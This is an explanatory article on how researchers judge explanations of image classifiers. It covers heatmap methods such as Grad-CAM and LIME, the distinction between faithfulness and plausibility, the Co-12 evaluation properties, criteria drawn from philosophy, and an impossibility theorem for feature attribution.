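# Subjective criteria for judging explanations of image classifiers

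## What an explanation of an image classifier is and what judging it involves

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "husky" or "tennis ball". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that nobody chose by hand. A person cannot tell from reading those weights why a particular photograph was labelled a husky. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and an image and produce something a person can understand, such as a coloured overlay on the photograph, a list of concepts or a set of example pictures. The many existing methods can disagree about the same photograph, so someone has to decide which explanations are good, and this is harder than producing them.

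### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph typically enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern. Each filter's results, laid out by position, form a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero (ReLU) and, after some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (pooling), which shrinks the map.

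The next layer applies its own filters to this stack of maps, and so on for each later layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced which patterns activate which maps in such a network. They found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth.

At the top, one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score $S_c$. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

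$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

With two classes, scores of 3 for "husky" and 1 for "wolf" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier labels the image "husky".

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections, as distinct from its learned weights. Four architectures matter most for what follows.

- **AlexNet**, from Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its first filters are large, 11 by 11 pixels, and move four pixels at a time. It won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.
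- **VGG16**, from Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, has sixteen layers with weights and uses 3-by-3 filters throughout. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7-by-7 patch as one big filter, with fewer weights.
- **ResNet50**, from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, has fifty layers and adds shortcuts that carry a block's input $x$ around the block and add it to the output, $y = F(x) + x$. The block then has to learn only a correction, which makes deep networks much easier to train.
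- **ConvNeXt**, from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, is a ResNet rebuilt step by step to resemble a vision Transformer, a rival design that came from language processing. It cuts the image into 4-by-4 patches at the start, uses 7-by-7 filters that each work on a single channel, and has fewer ReLU-like steps, but it remains purely convolutional.

### Heatmaps

The most common explanation is a heatmap, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the classifier's output. Heatmaps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps. Methods differ in how they define importance.

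Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient. Close to a given image $I_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the class score well enough:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's importance is the largest absolute value among its entries in $w$ for the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so the method takes very little computation. It measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel rather than the effect of removing the pixel.

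Occlusion directly tests how a classifier's output changes when pixels are hidden. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply and changed the label to "tennis ball". The method takes a lot of computing time. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, counts 3,136 runs of the network for one ordinary image with patches four pixels wide.

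LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also hides parts of the picture, but hides many at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random selections of them, perhaps a thousand times, and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered picture $z$. Finally it fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

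$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which superpixels are present and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to pictures closer to the original $x$. The superpixels with the largest positive weights in $g$ are the explanation. For a photograph that a network labelled "electric guitar" although the guitar was acoustic, LIME picked out the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. The choice of superpixels also sets a limit: as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches can explain that.

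### Grad-CAM, worked through

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the last convolutional layer instead of on the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its feature maps respond to meaningful things such as object parts and still keep their positions, which the fully connected layers lose. The method first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ positions. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

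$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose a photograph shows a husky on the left and snow on the right, and the last layer has only two feature maps, one that responds to fur and one that responds to snow. The numbers are invented:

$$A^{\text{fur}} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{snow}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

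Let the gradients of the "husky" score be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.4\\ 0.6 & 0.2\end{pmatrix} \text{ for fur}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & -0.3\\ -0.2 & -0.2\end{pmatrix} \text{ for snow.}$$

Their averages are 0.5 and −0.2, so fur counts for "husky" and snow counts against it. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.1\\ 0.8 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

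and ReLU leaves 2 and 0.8 in the left column and zeros in the right. Stretched to the size of the photograph, the heatmap glows over the dog. For "wolf" the feature maps stay the same and only the gradients change. If their averages come to −0.1 for fur and 0.5 for snow, the result is 0 and 1.4 in the top row and 0.3 and 1 in the bottom row, and the glow moves to the snow.

The calculation loses information in two steps. ReLU removes evidence against the class, and Selvaraju and colleagues wanted this because without ReLU their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. Averaging removes information about where in a feature map the gradient was strong. Fur at the top left had a gradient of 0.8 and fur at the bottom right had 0.2, but both end up with the average, 0.5.

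The network's layout also affects how a heatmap looks. VGG16's last feature maps are 14 by 14 and ResNet50's are 7 by 7, so a single Grad-CAM cell covers a patch about 16 pixels wide in VGG16 and 32 in ResNet50. If ResNet50's heatmap looks blobbier, that is partly because its grid is coarser. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

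### Concepts and feature visualisation

A heatmap marks a region of the image, but the viewer has to guess what about that region mattered, such as the beak or just a bright patch. Concept explanations name what mattered in words. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes concept bottleneck models and several related methods. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have defined, such as "opacity" in a chest X-ray, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A doctor can change a concept's value and see how the diagnosis changes. The network has to be built with this concept layer, whereas Grad-CAM and LIME work on a network that has already been trained. Even with the layer, the model can pick up shortcuts in the data and bypass the meaning people gave to a concept. Prototype methods, a related family, explain a label by pointing to similar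 cases from the training data.

Feature visualisation shows what a part of the network responds to in general. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the score for one class, with a penalty on extreme values. This produced a synthetic picture of what the network treats as that class. Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest responses of a feature map across a set of photographs and projected each back to pixels. One set of patches seemed to have nothing in common until the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. Such pictures describe the model, but showing that the grass map contributed to the label on a given photograph takes a further step.

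### Faithful and plausible

The most important distinction in this field is between *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about language software, but its definitions apply unchanged to images.

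In the standard example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On another sixty photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

This classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf" because of the snow. A heatmap that highlights the snow is therefore faithful, but it looks like a malfunction to a viewer who expects to see the ears and muzzle highlighted. A heatmap that highlights the husky's face looks right but is unfaithful. A viewer who prefers the sensible-looking heatmap picks the wrong one, and may end up trusting a classifier that detects snow.

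An explanation can be easy to read but implausible. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog in support of the label "cat". Anyone can see what it highlights, but nobody would find it a sensible reason for the label. The snow heatmap is another example. Selvaraju and colleagues claim that more faithful explanations are typically less interpretable, since a completely faithful one would describe the entire model. This is a tension between faithfulness and how much a person can take in, so it gives no reason to favour explanations that match what the person already expected.

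*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because people want an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. The potential harm is clearest when someone acts on the explanation. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it, may be worse off than with no explanation.

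### Two comparisons that look alike

Studies often print a row of heatmaps side by side, and what the row can show depends on what varies along it.

Alber ran nine explanation methods on one photograph with one VGG16. The network and its prediction are the same each time, so any difference between the heatmaps comes from the methods. Two heatmaps can differ and both be correct, because the methods can measure different things. For example, the gradient and occlusion heatmaps will differ if slightly changing a pixel's brightness affects the prediction a lot but removing the patch around it has little effect.

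Selvaraju and colleagues also held the method fixed and changed the network. They printed Grad-CAM heatmaps for VGG and ResNet on the same picture of a cat and a dog, and in a study of trust they compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG16, using only images that both networks had labelled correctly. A difference between the explanations may mean that the networks rely on different evidence, or it may arise because the method has a finer grid in one network than in the other. Two networks with different names also usually differ in more than architecture, and training alone can affect performance. When Liu and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a modern training procedure without changing its layers, its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent.

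A comparison of networks can be mistaken for a comparison of explanation methods, and vice versa. If Grad-CAM gives a tidy heatmap for ResNet50 and a ragged one for AlexNet, the ragged heatmap may accurately show that AlexNet's evidence is scattered, so it isn't enough to conclude that Grad-CAM works badly on AlexNet. Larger studies vary both the method and the network. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), for example, covers ten methods and four architectures, so it can support either comparison as long as the analysis keeps them separate.

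### Why there is usually no answer key

Explanations would be simple to judge if each photograph came with a record of the pixels the network had used. Many datasets instead include markings made by people, such as a box around the husky or a trace of its outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that these markings show where the target is, while the evidence a model relies on is internal and need not lie in the same place. If a classifier relies on the background, a score based on the box penalises a heatmap that is faithful to the model and rewards one that highlights the dog.

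The evidence a network used is hidden even from someone who can read every weight and intermediate value. VGG16 has 138 million weights, and almost any pixel can slightly affect the score. The phrase "the pixels the network used" has no definite meaning until somebody says what counts as use, and the gradient, occlusion and LIME each define use differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem for text, where researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

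For some very simple models, the correct explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that could use at most ten words per review, so they knew exactly which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on small text classifiers, but much weaker evidence that it works on a ResNet50 image classifier.

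*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) notes that, for ordinary image networks, researchers mostly fall back on removing pixels and watching the output. In an early version of this, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference and measured how closely other heatmaps matched their ranking of regions in 2,510 images. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168, so they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. They may well be right about which method is better, but 0.254 is weak agreement, and the reference was itself an explanation method whose results depend on the size and colour of the square used to cover parts of the image.

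## The criteria researchers have proposed

Researchers have no correct explanations to compare against, so they have tried to define what makes an explanation good. Some wrote a short list of criteria for a new method of their own. Others surveyed the field or borrowed from psychology and the philosophy of science. Their lists overlap, but researchers often use the same word to mean different things. They can check some of the criteria by running the model, but have only people's opinions to go on for the rest.

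### Criteria that came with a method

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a visual explanation to be class-discriminative, meaning that it localises the target category in the image, and to have a high enough resolution to capture fine detail. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation failed the first criterion because it produced nearly the same sharp image for both animals. Grad-CAM distinguished the animals but failed the second criterion, because its coarse heatmap over the cat did not show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, highlighted the cat's stripes.

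Their definition of class discrimination combines two requirements, that the heatmap change with the class and that it land on the target category. Anyone can check the first by computing the heatmap for both classes, but the second depends on where people say the category is. The faithful snow heatmap for "wolf" could therefore meet the first requirement and fail the second.

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) proposed criteria for concepts instead. They worried that people interpret scores for pixels and other single features however they like. In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw identical explanations of this kind confidently found evidence for opposite conclusions. Existing concept methods were limited too, because they could test only concepts somebody had thought of and labelled by hand.

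Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), finds concepts automatically. It cuts photographs of one class into segments at three resolutions, passes each segment through the network, and groups the segments that produce similar activations. It then scores each group by how often moving an image's internal representation towards the concept raises the network's score for the class. They set three criteria for the resulting concepts and tested each on Inception-V3, a convolutional network from Google.

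- **Meaningfulness**: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. Thirty participants had to pick the more meaningful of two sets of segments, one from ACE and one random. They picked ACE's 95.6 per cent of the time. When they described a concept in one word, 56 per cent on average used the commonest word or a synonym.
- **Coherency**: examples of one concept look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Participants looked for the odd one out among six images and were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts, against 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand.
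- **Importance**: the concept's presence is necessary for the correct prediction. Removing the five most important concepts made the network mislabel more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right.

People take the odd-one-out test, but each question has a right answer, so the test does not depend on their opinions. The importance test requires no human participants, and some of its results were surprising. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the fifty training photographs they examined. The criterion counts any concept that is necessary for the model's prediction, including jerseys. Their illustration, in which the object is necessary and the background colour is not, holds for a sensible model but not necessarily for every model.

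Later work used the same terms with different meanings. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) defines coherency, complexity and faithfulness as computed measures for concepts, with coherency meaning that high-scoring concepts express the content of the original image well. In the survey that follows, "coherence" means agreement with what people already believe. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that an explanation is "coherent" unless they know which definition is being used.

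### Twelve properties, and how often anyone measured them

The fullest list comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They wanted to describe methods by a profile of separate qualities instead of simply calling them interpretable or not. They collected twelve qualities from the literature, gave each a name beginning with "co", and called them the Co-12 properties. The rest of this account uses the names in brackets below.

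| Property | Meaning | Observation that would show it | Is an opinion needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (faithfulness) | The explanation is true to the model | Changing the features with the highest scores changes the output most | No |
| Completeness | The explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour | The highlighted part alone yields the original label, and the rest alone does not | No for the output; usually yes for the internal reasoning |
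| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Repeated runs give the same result | No |
| Continuity (stability) | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Slight noise that leaves the output alone also leaves the explanation alone | No |
| Contrastivity | The explanation separates this label from others | The heatmaps for "husky" and "wolf" differ | No |
| Covariate complexity | The features in the explanation make sense to people | A concept picks out the same object part in many images | Yes, at least to label the parts |
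| Compactness (simplicity) | The explanation is small | A count of pixels, regions or concepts | No |
| Composition | The format is clear | Readers understand one format better than another | Usually |
| Confidence | The explanation includes accurate information about certainty | Stated uncertainty matches measured error | No |
| Context | The explanation suits the user's needs | People with a real task can use it | Users are needed, their opinions less so |
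| Coherence (plausibility) | The explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | High ratings, or overlap with regions that people marked | Yes, directly or through the markings |
| Controllability | The user can correct or steer the explanation | The explanation improves after feedback | Users are needed |

Nauta and colleagues then surveyed how researchers evaluate explanation methods in practice. They found 312 papers introducing such methods at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these papers, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58 per cent included some quantitative evaluation and 22 per cent included a user study. Only 23 per cent of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about sixteen of the 312 papers.

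Seventy-three of the papers measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence. A method's inventors could therefore report a number, which looks more rigorous than a hand-picked picture, even if they had measured only agreement with expectations. The counts stop at 2020 and cover prestigious venues, so they may not describe the field as a whole. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was already falling. Researchers still use the list. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, adopts several of the properties and measures coherence by agreement between explanation methods.

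An explanation can easily satisfy some of these properties without reflecting how the model works. A procedure that ignored the model and always drew the same small spot in the middle of the picture would score perfectly on consistency, continuity and compactness, but it would fail on contrastivity and correctness. Good scores on the first three properties are therefore informative only if the explanation also passes the last two.

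Consistency also has a stricter version, called implementation invariance: two models that give the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations, even if they work differently internally. The rule doesn't cover a VGG16 and a ResNet50 that agree on a thousand photographs, because they may disagree on the next one, so an explanation method can give them different heatmaps without breaking it.

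### Goodness and satisfaction

Psychologists considered the problem from the user's perspective. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argued that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the listener knows and wants to do, so it is not a property of the statement itself. They still thought it useful to judge explanations on paper, so they separated two judgements.

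Researchers who did not build the system judge *goodness* in advance and out of context, using a yes-or-no checklist with items on whether the explanation is sufficiently detailed, complete and actionable. *Satisfaction* is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users rate it after working with the system, on a five-point scale with eight items. Most of the wording is the same in both instruments, but an explanation that passes the checklist can still leave users dissatisfied.

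The *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the checklist as an objective evaluation and the satisfaction scale as a subjective one, but "independent" would describe the checklist better than "objective". An outside expert has no stake in the method, which removes one source of bias, but an expert who ticks "sufficiently complete" is still reporting an impression. Neither instrument involves running the model. On one item of the satisfaction scale, users rate how far they agree that the explanation shows them how accurate the tool is, and they can agree strongly while being quite wrong about its accuracy.

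Hoffman and colleagues treated satisfaction as a step towards appropriate trust and better performance. They hypothesised that good and satisfying explanations give users a better mental model of the system, which then leads to both. Satisfaction is useful evidence to the extent that this hypothesis is true. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, treats satisfaction and comprehension as separate targets for evaluation, and reports an argument that neither is a good predictor of how well teams of people and AI will perform.

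### Definitions taken from theories of explanation

Other proposals start from a definition of explanation. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) adapts one that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based on a formal theory of causes. In the adapted version, an explanation of a label is a minimal subset of the image's pixels that is sufficient for the model to give that label when all the other pixels have the background colour. Halpern and Pearl also required that an explanation not be obvious, meaning that the user could have imagined a different one. Sun and colleagues assume this holds for all but extremely trivial images.

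Suppose a model labels a photograph "husky" whenever the muzzle is visible, and also whenever both ears are. Under this definition, the muzzle alone is an explanation, and so are the two ears together. The muzzle plus the left ear is sufficient but not minimal, as is the whole photograph. One image can therefore have several correct explanations, so two people who give different ones may both be right.

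The same case shows that a set of parts can be sufficient even though none of them is necessary. The classifier still outputs "husky" from the ears if the muzzle is hidden, and from the muzzle if an ear is hidden. None of the three parts would count as important under the criterion Ghorbani and colleagues proposed for concepts, although each belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

Finding an exact minimal set is intractable for real images because checking every subset takes time exponential in the number of pixels. DeepCover, Sun and colleagues' tool, approximates one. It masks random parts of the image two thousand times, ranks the pixels by how their presence relates to the label, and adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the classifier gives the original label again. If the ranking in the husky example were left ear, muzzle, right ear, the tool would stop after adding the muzzle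 and keep the left ear unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues expect these unneeded parts to be small and cite evidence that people prefer explanations with some redundancy.

#### Criticisable and hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch proposed that good explanations are *hard to vary*, meaning that changing their details spoils them. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. It treats a heatmap as only a measurement, and an explanation as a statement in ordinary language about what the model does, which predicts the model's output on new images. The explanation should be criticisable, hard to vary and non-authoritarian (it should not matter who proposed it).

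Researchers give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. "It tells meadows from deserts" is a good explanation of the classifier's behaviour because anyone can criticise it by showing the model a cow in a desert. The explanation is also hard to vary, because it would no longer predict the model's behaviour if "meadow" were replaced with "airplane".

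Schirris and colleagues tried the approach on a model that scores the risk from colorectal cancer in tissue images. One part of the explanation, suggested by published analyses, was that well-differentiated tissue lowers the score. They moved a window across the slides to include more or less of a given feature, and found that healthy glands often raised the score. That part of the explanation was therefore wrong. A heatmap alone could not have been wrong in the same way, because it contains no general claim.

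Next they gave a language model a description of each patch along with an explanation, and had it predict whether the risk score was high or low. With the detailed explanation, the language model scored 0.62 on 132 patches, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also scored 0.62 with a one-line version, in which tumour cells raise the risk score and lymphocytes lower it, and 0.55 with an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels. The extra detail made no measurable difference to prediction, so this test gives no reason to think that the detail is hard to vary. Schirris and colleagues suspect that sorting risk scores into just "high" and "low" was too coarse to reveal the detail's value.

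#### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the longest philosophical list of criteria. They write about mechanistic interpretability, which seeks causal accounts of a network's internal workings. Their motivating example is two papers that gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and they distinguish virtues from properties that researchers merely value.

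Falsifiability is indispensable on their account, as is tracing a causal chain. To choose between explanations that have both, they rank three virtues highest: simplicity, being hard to vary, and *fruitfulness*, which is the probability that the explanation assigns to data nobody had seen when it was made. They also value *unification*, where one explanation connects many observations, and appeal to general laws. Their formal version of Deutsch's idea is that an explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

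$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex the explanation is.

Suppose the explanation is "if there is snow, the model answers 'wolf' with probability 0.95", but the model answered "husky" for one of sixty snowy photographs. Adding "except for photograph 17" to cover that case raises the probability of the observation from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of about 4.2 bits. But picking out one photograph among sixty adds about 5.9 bits to the explanation's length. This is more than the gain, so the formula counts the edit as a bad patch.

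The result depends on $k$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. Counting parts and measuring description length can give opposite answers. On a 224-by-224 image, a solid rectangle of 900 pixels can be described with four numbers, or about 31 bits. A set of 200 scattered pixels has fewer parts, but listing their positions takes nearly 1,900 bits. Most researchers who measure the simplicity of a heatmap count pixels, and by that measure the scattered pixels are simpler.

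| Criterion | Proposed or used by | Observation that would show it | Is an opinion needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class discrimination | Selvaraju and colleagues | The heatmap changes with the class and falls on that class's object | Only to mark the object |
| Fine detail | Selvaraju and colleagues | The heatmap resolves small features such as stripes | To decide which features matter |
| Meaningfulness | Ghorbani and colleagues | People independently choose the same word for a concept | Yes, with a check on agreement |
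| Coherency of concepts | Ghorbani and colleagues | People find the odd one out | No, but people must take the test |
| Importance of concepts | Ghorbani and colleagues | Removing the concept makes the label wrong | No |
| Goodness | Hoffman and colleagues | Independent judges tick the checklist | Yes |
| Satisfaction | Hoffman and colleagues | Users give high ratings after using the system | Yes |
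| Sufficiency | Sun and colleagues | The chosen pixels alone yield the label | No |
| Minimality | Sun and colleagues | No smaller selection from those pixels yields the label | No |
| Not being obvious | Sun and colleagues | The user could have imagined another explanation | Yes |
| Being criticisable | Schirris and colleagues | Someone can name an image that would prove the explanation wrong | No |
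| Being hard to vary | Schirris and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Swapping a detail makes predictions worse | No, once someone has chosen a measure |
| Being non-authoritarian | Schirris and colleagues | The case for the explanation stands without its author's name | Some judgement |
| Fruitfulness | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The explanation predicts outputs for new images | No |
| Simplicity | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The explanation has few parts or a short description | Only to choose the measure |
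| Unification | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | One explanation accounts for many observations together | No |
| Appeal to general laws | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The explanation follows from a principle that holds across networks | Some judgement |

### Where the criteria conflict

Simpler explanations tend to be less complete. As Nauta and colleagues point out, an explanation that shows one relevant pixel may be correct but is probably incomplete. One that shows the full image is complete, in that it yields the right label, but it doesn't show which parts mattered. Real explanations fall somewhere between. In the ACE experiments, the top five concepts were enough to restore roughly 80 per cent of the network's accuracy. A longer list would explain more of the network's behaviour but would be harder to read.

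Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest handling the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy by looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier. This means discarding any explanation if another is simpler and at least as accurate, or more accurate and at least as simple. The choice between the five concepts and a list of twenty still depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking a model for hidden shortcuts needs the long list more than someone who wants the gist.

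The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is more serious because it arises when the model relies on something unexpected, such as snow or basketball jerseys, which is when a developer most needs a faithful explanation. Nauta and colleagues report that several researchers worry that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect and penalise methods that reflect the network more closely.

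Bernease Herman proposes two steps. A researcher first makes the explanation as correct and complete as possible, without trying to simplify it, and only then adapts it to human readers. This keeps readers' preferences out of the first step. The second step can still make the explanation less accurate, for instance if someone removes snow from the explanation because it looks like noise, so the simplified version also needs testing against the model.

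### What the impossibility theorem proves

Some criteria, called axioms, can be checked by mathematical proof, without an observer or an experiment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can meet two popular axioms and still leave a user no better off than guessing.

*Completeness* here is narrower than the property of the same name in Nauta's list. It means that the scores $\Phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the image $x$ and its average output over a baseline $\mu$, which is often a single black image:

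$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

*Linearity* applies to a model whose output is the sum of separate contributions from its features. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model. Two widely used methods satisfy both axioms. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, and SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory.

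The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output depends on one feature near its present value, say within a distance $\delta$. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and must decide between them from the scores alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

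$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that never looks at the model achieves equality, with 0.5 for each.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline puts some weight inside that range but outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of models contains every model that behaves in the chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the candidate behaviours are piecewise linear.

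An example with a single pixel shows why the result holds. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, and the baseline is black, which is 0. Model A outputs the brightness itself. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls, passing through 0.5 at brightness 0.5. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual pixel, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. Brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, but someone who sees only the score can't tell which model they have.

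Bilodeau and colleagues proved that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, does not guarantee that a method can answer questions about the model's local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable demands at once, which is a different and stronger claim. The theorem has exceptions, though falling outside it does not show that a method is reliable. It does not cover the plain gradient, which reliably detects the effect of a small enough change, or linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose attributions need not add up to the required total because it discards negative evidence.

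The theorem is also about the worst model in a class, and training might produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on convolutional networks trained on three small image datasets, by testing whether explanation methods could predict how the output responds to a change in a single pixel. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, the gradient, and its averaged version SmoothGrad all performed close to guessing. Single pixels are a hard and rather artificial case, since most people ask about regions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a heatmap can find a dog's head.

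They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model whose output changes only gradually. The test gives no false positives and detects more than 90 per cent of real effects.

### Three questions behind one heatmap

Deciding exactly what one wants to know is hard because "why husky?" can mean several things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts the possibilities along two axes. The first is the reference frame, or whether the question is about a single label ("why husky?") or a contrast ("why husky and not Shih-tzu?"). The second is granularity, or whether the question is about a narrow class or a whole group ("why dog?"). Hoffman and colleagues had earlier listed "why didn't it do z?" as a separate trigger for wanting an explanation, with its own goal.

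The answers can differ even for the same model and photograph. Suppose a classifier gives the probabilities in the top row below, and someone then hides either the fur pattern or the muzzle. The numbers are invented.

| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Other dogs | Not a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fur pattern hidden | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Muzzle hidden | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

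For "why husky?", the muzzle matters slightly more than the fur, because hiding it lowers the probability of "husky" by 0.30, against 0.25 for the fur. For "why husky and not Shih-tzu?", the fur matters most, because hiding it removes husky's 0.50 lead over Shih-tzu, while hiding the muzzle only halves that lead. For "why dog?", the fur does not matter, because the total probability of the dog classes stays at 0.90 when it is hidden, but falls to 0.45 when the muzzle is hidden.

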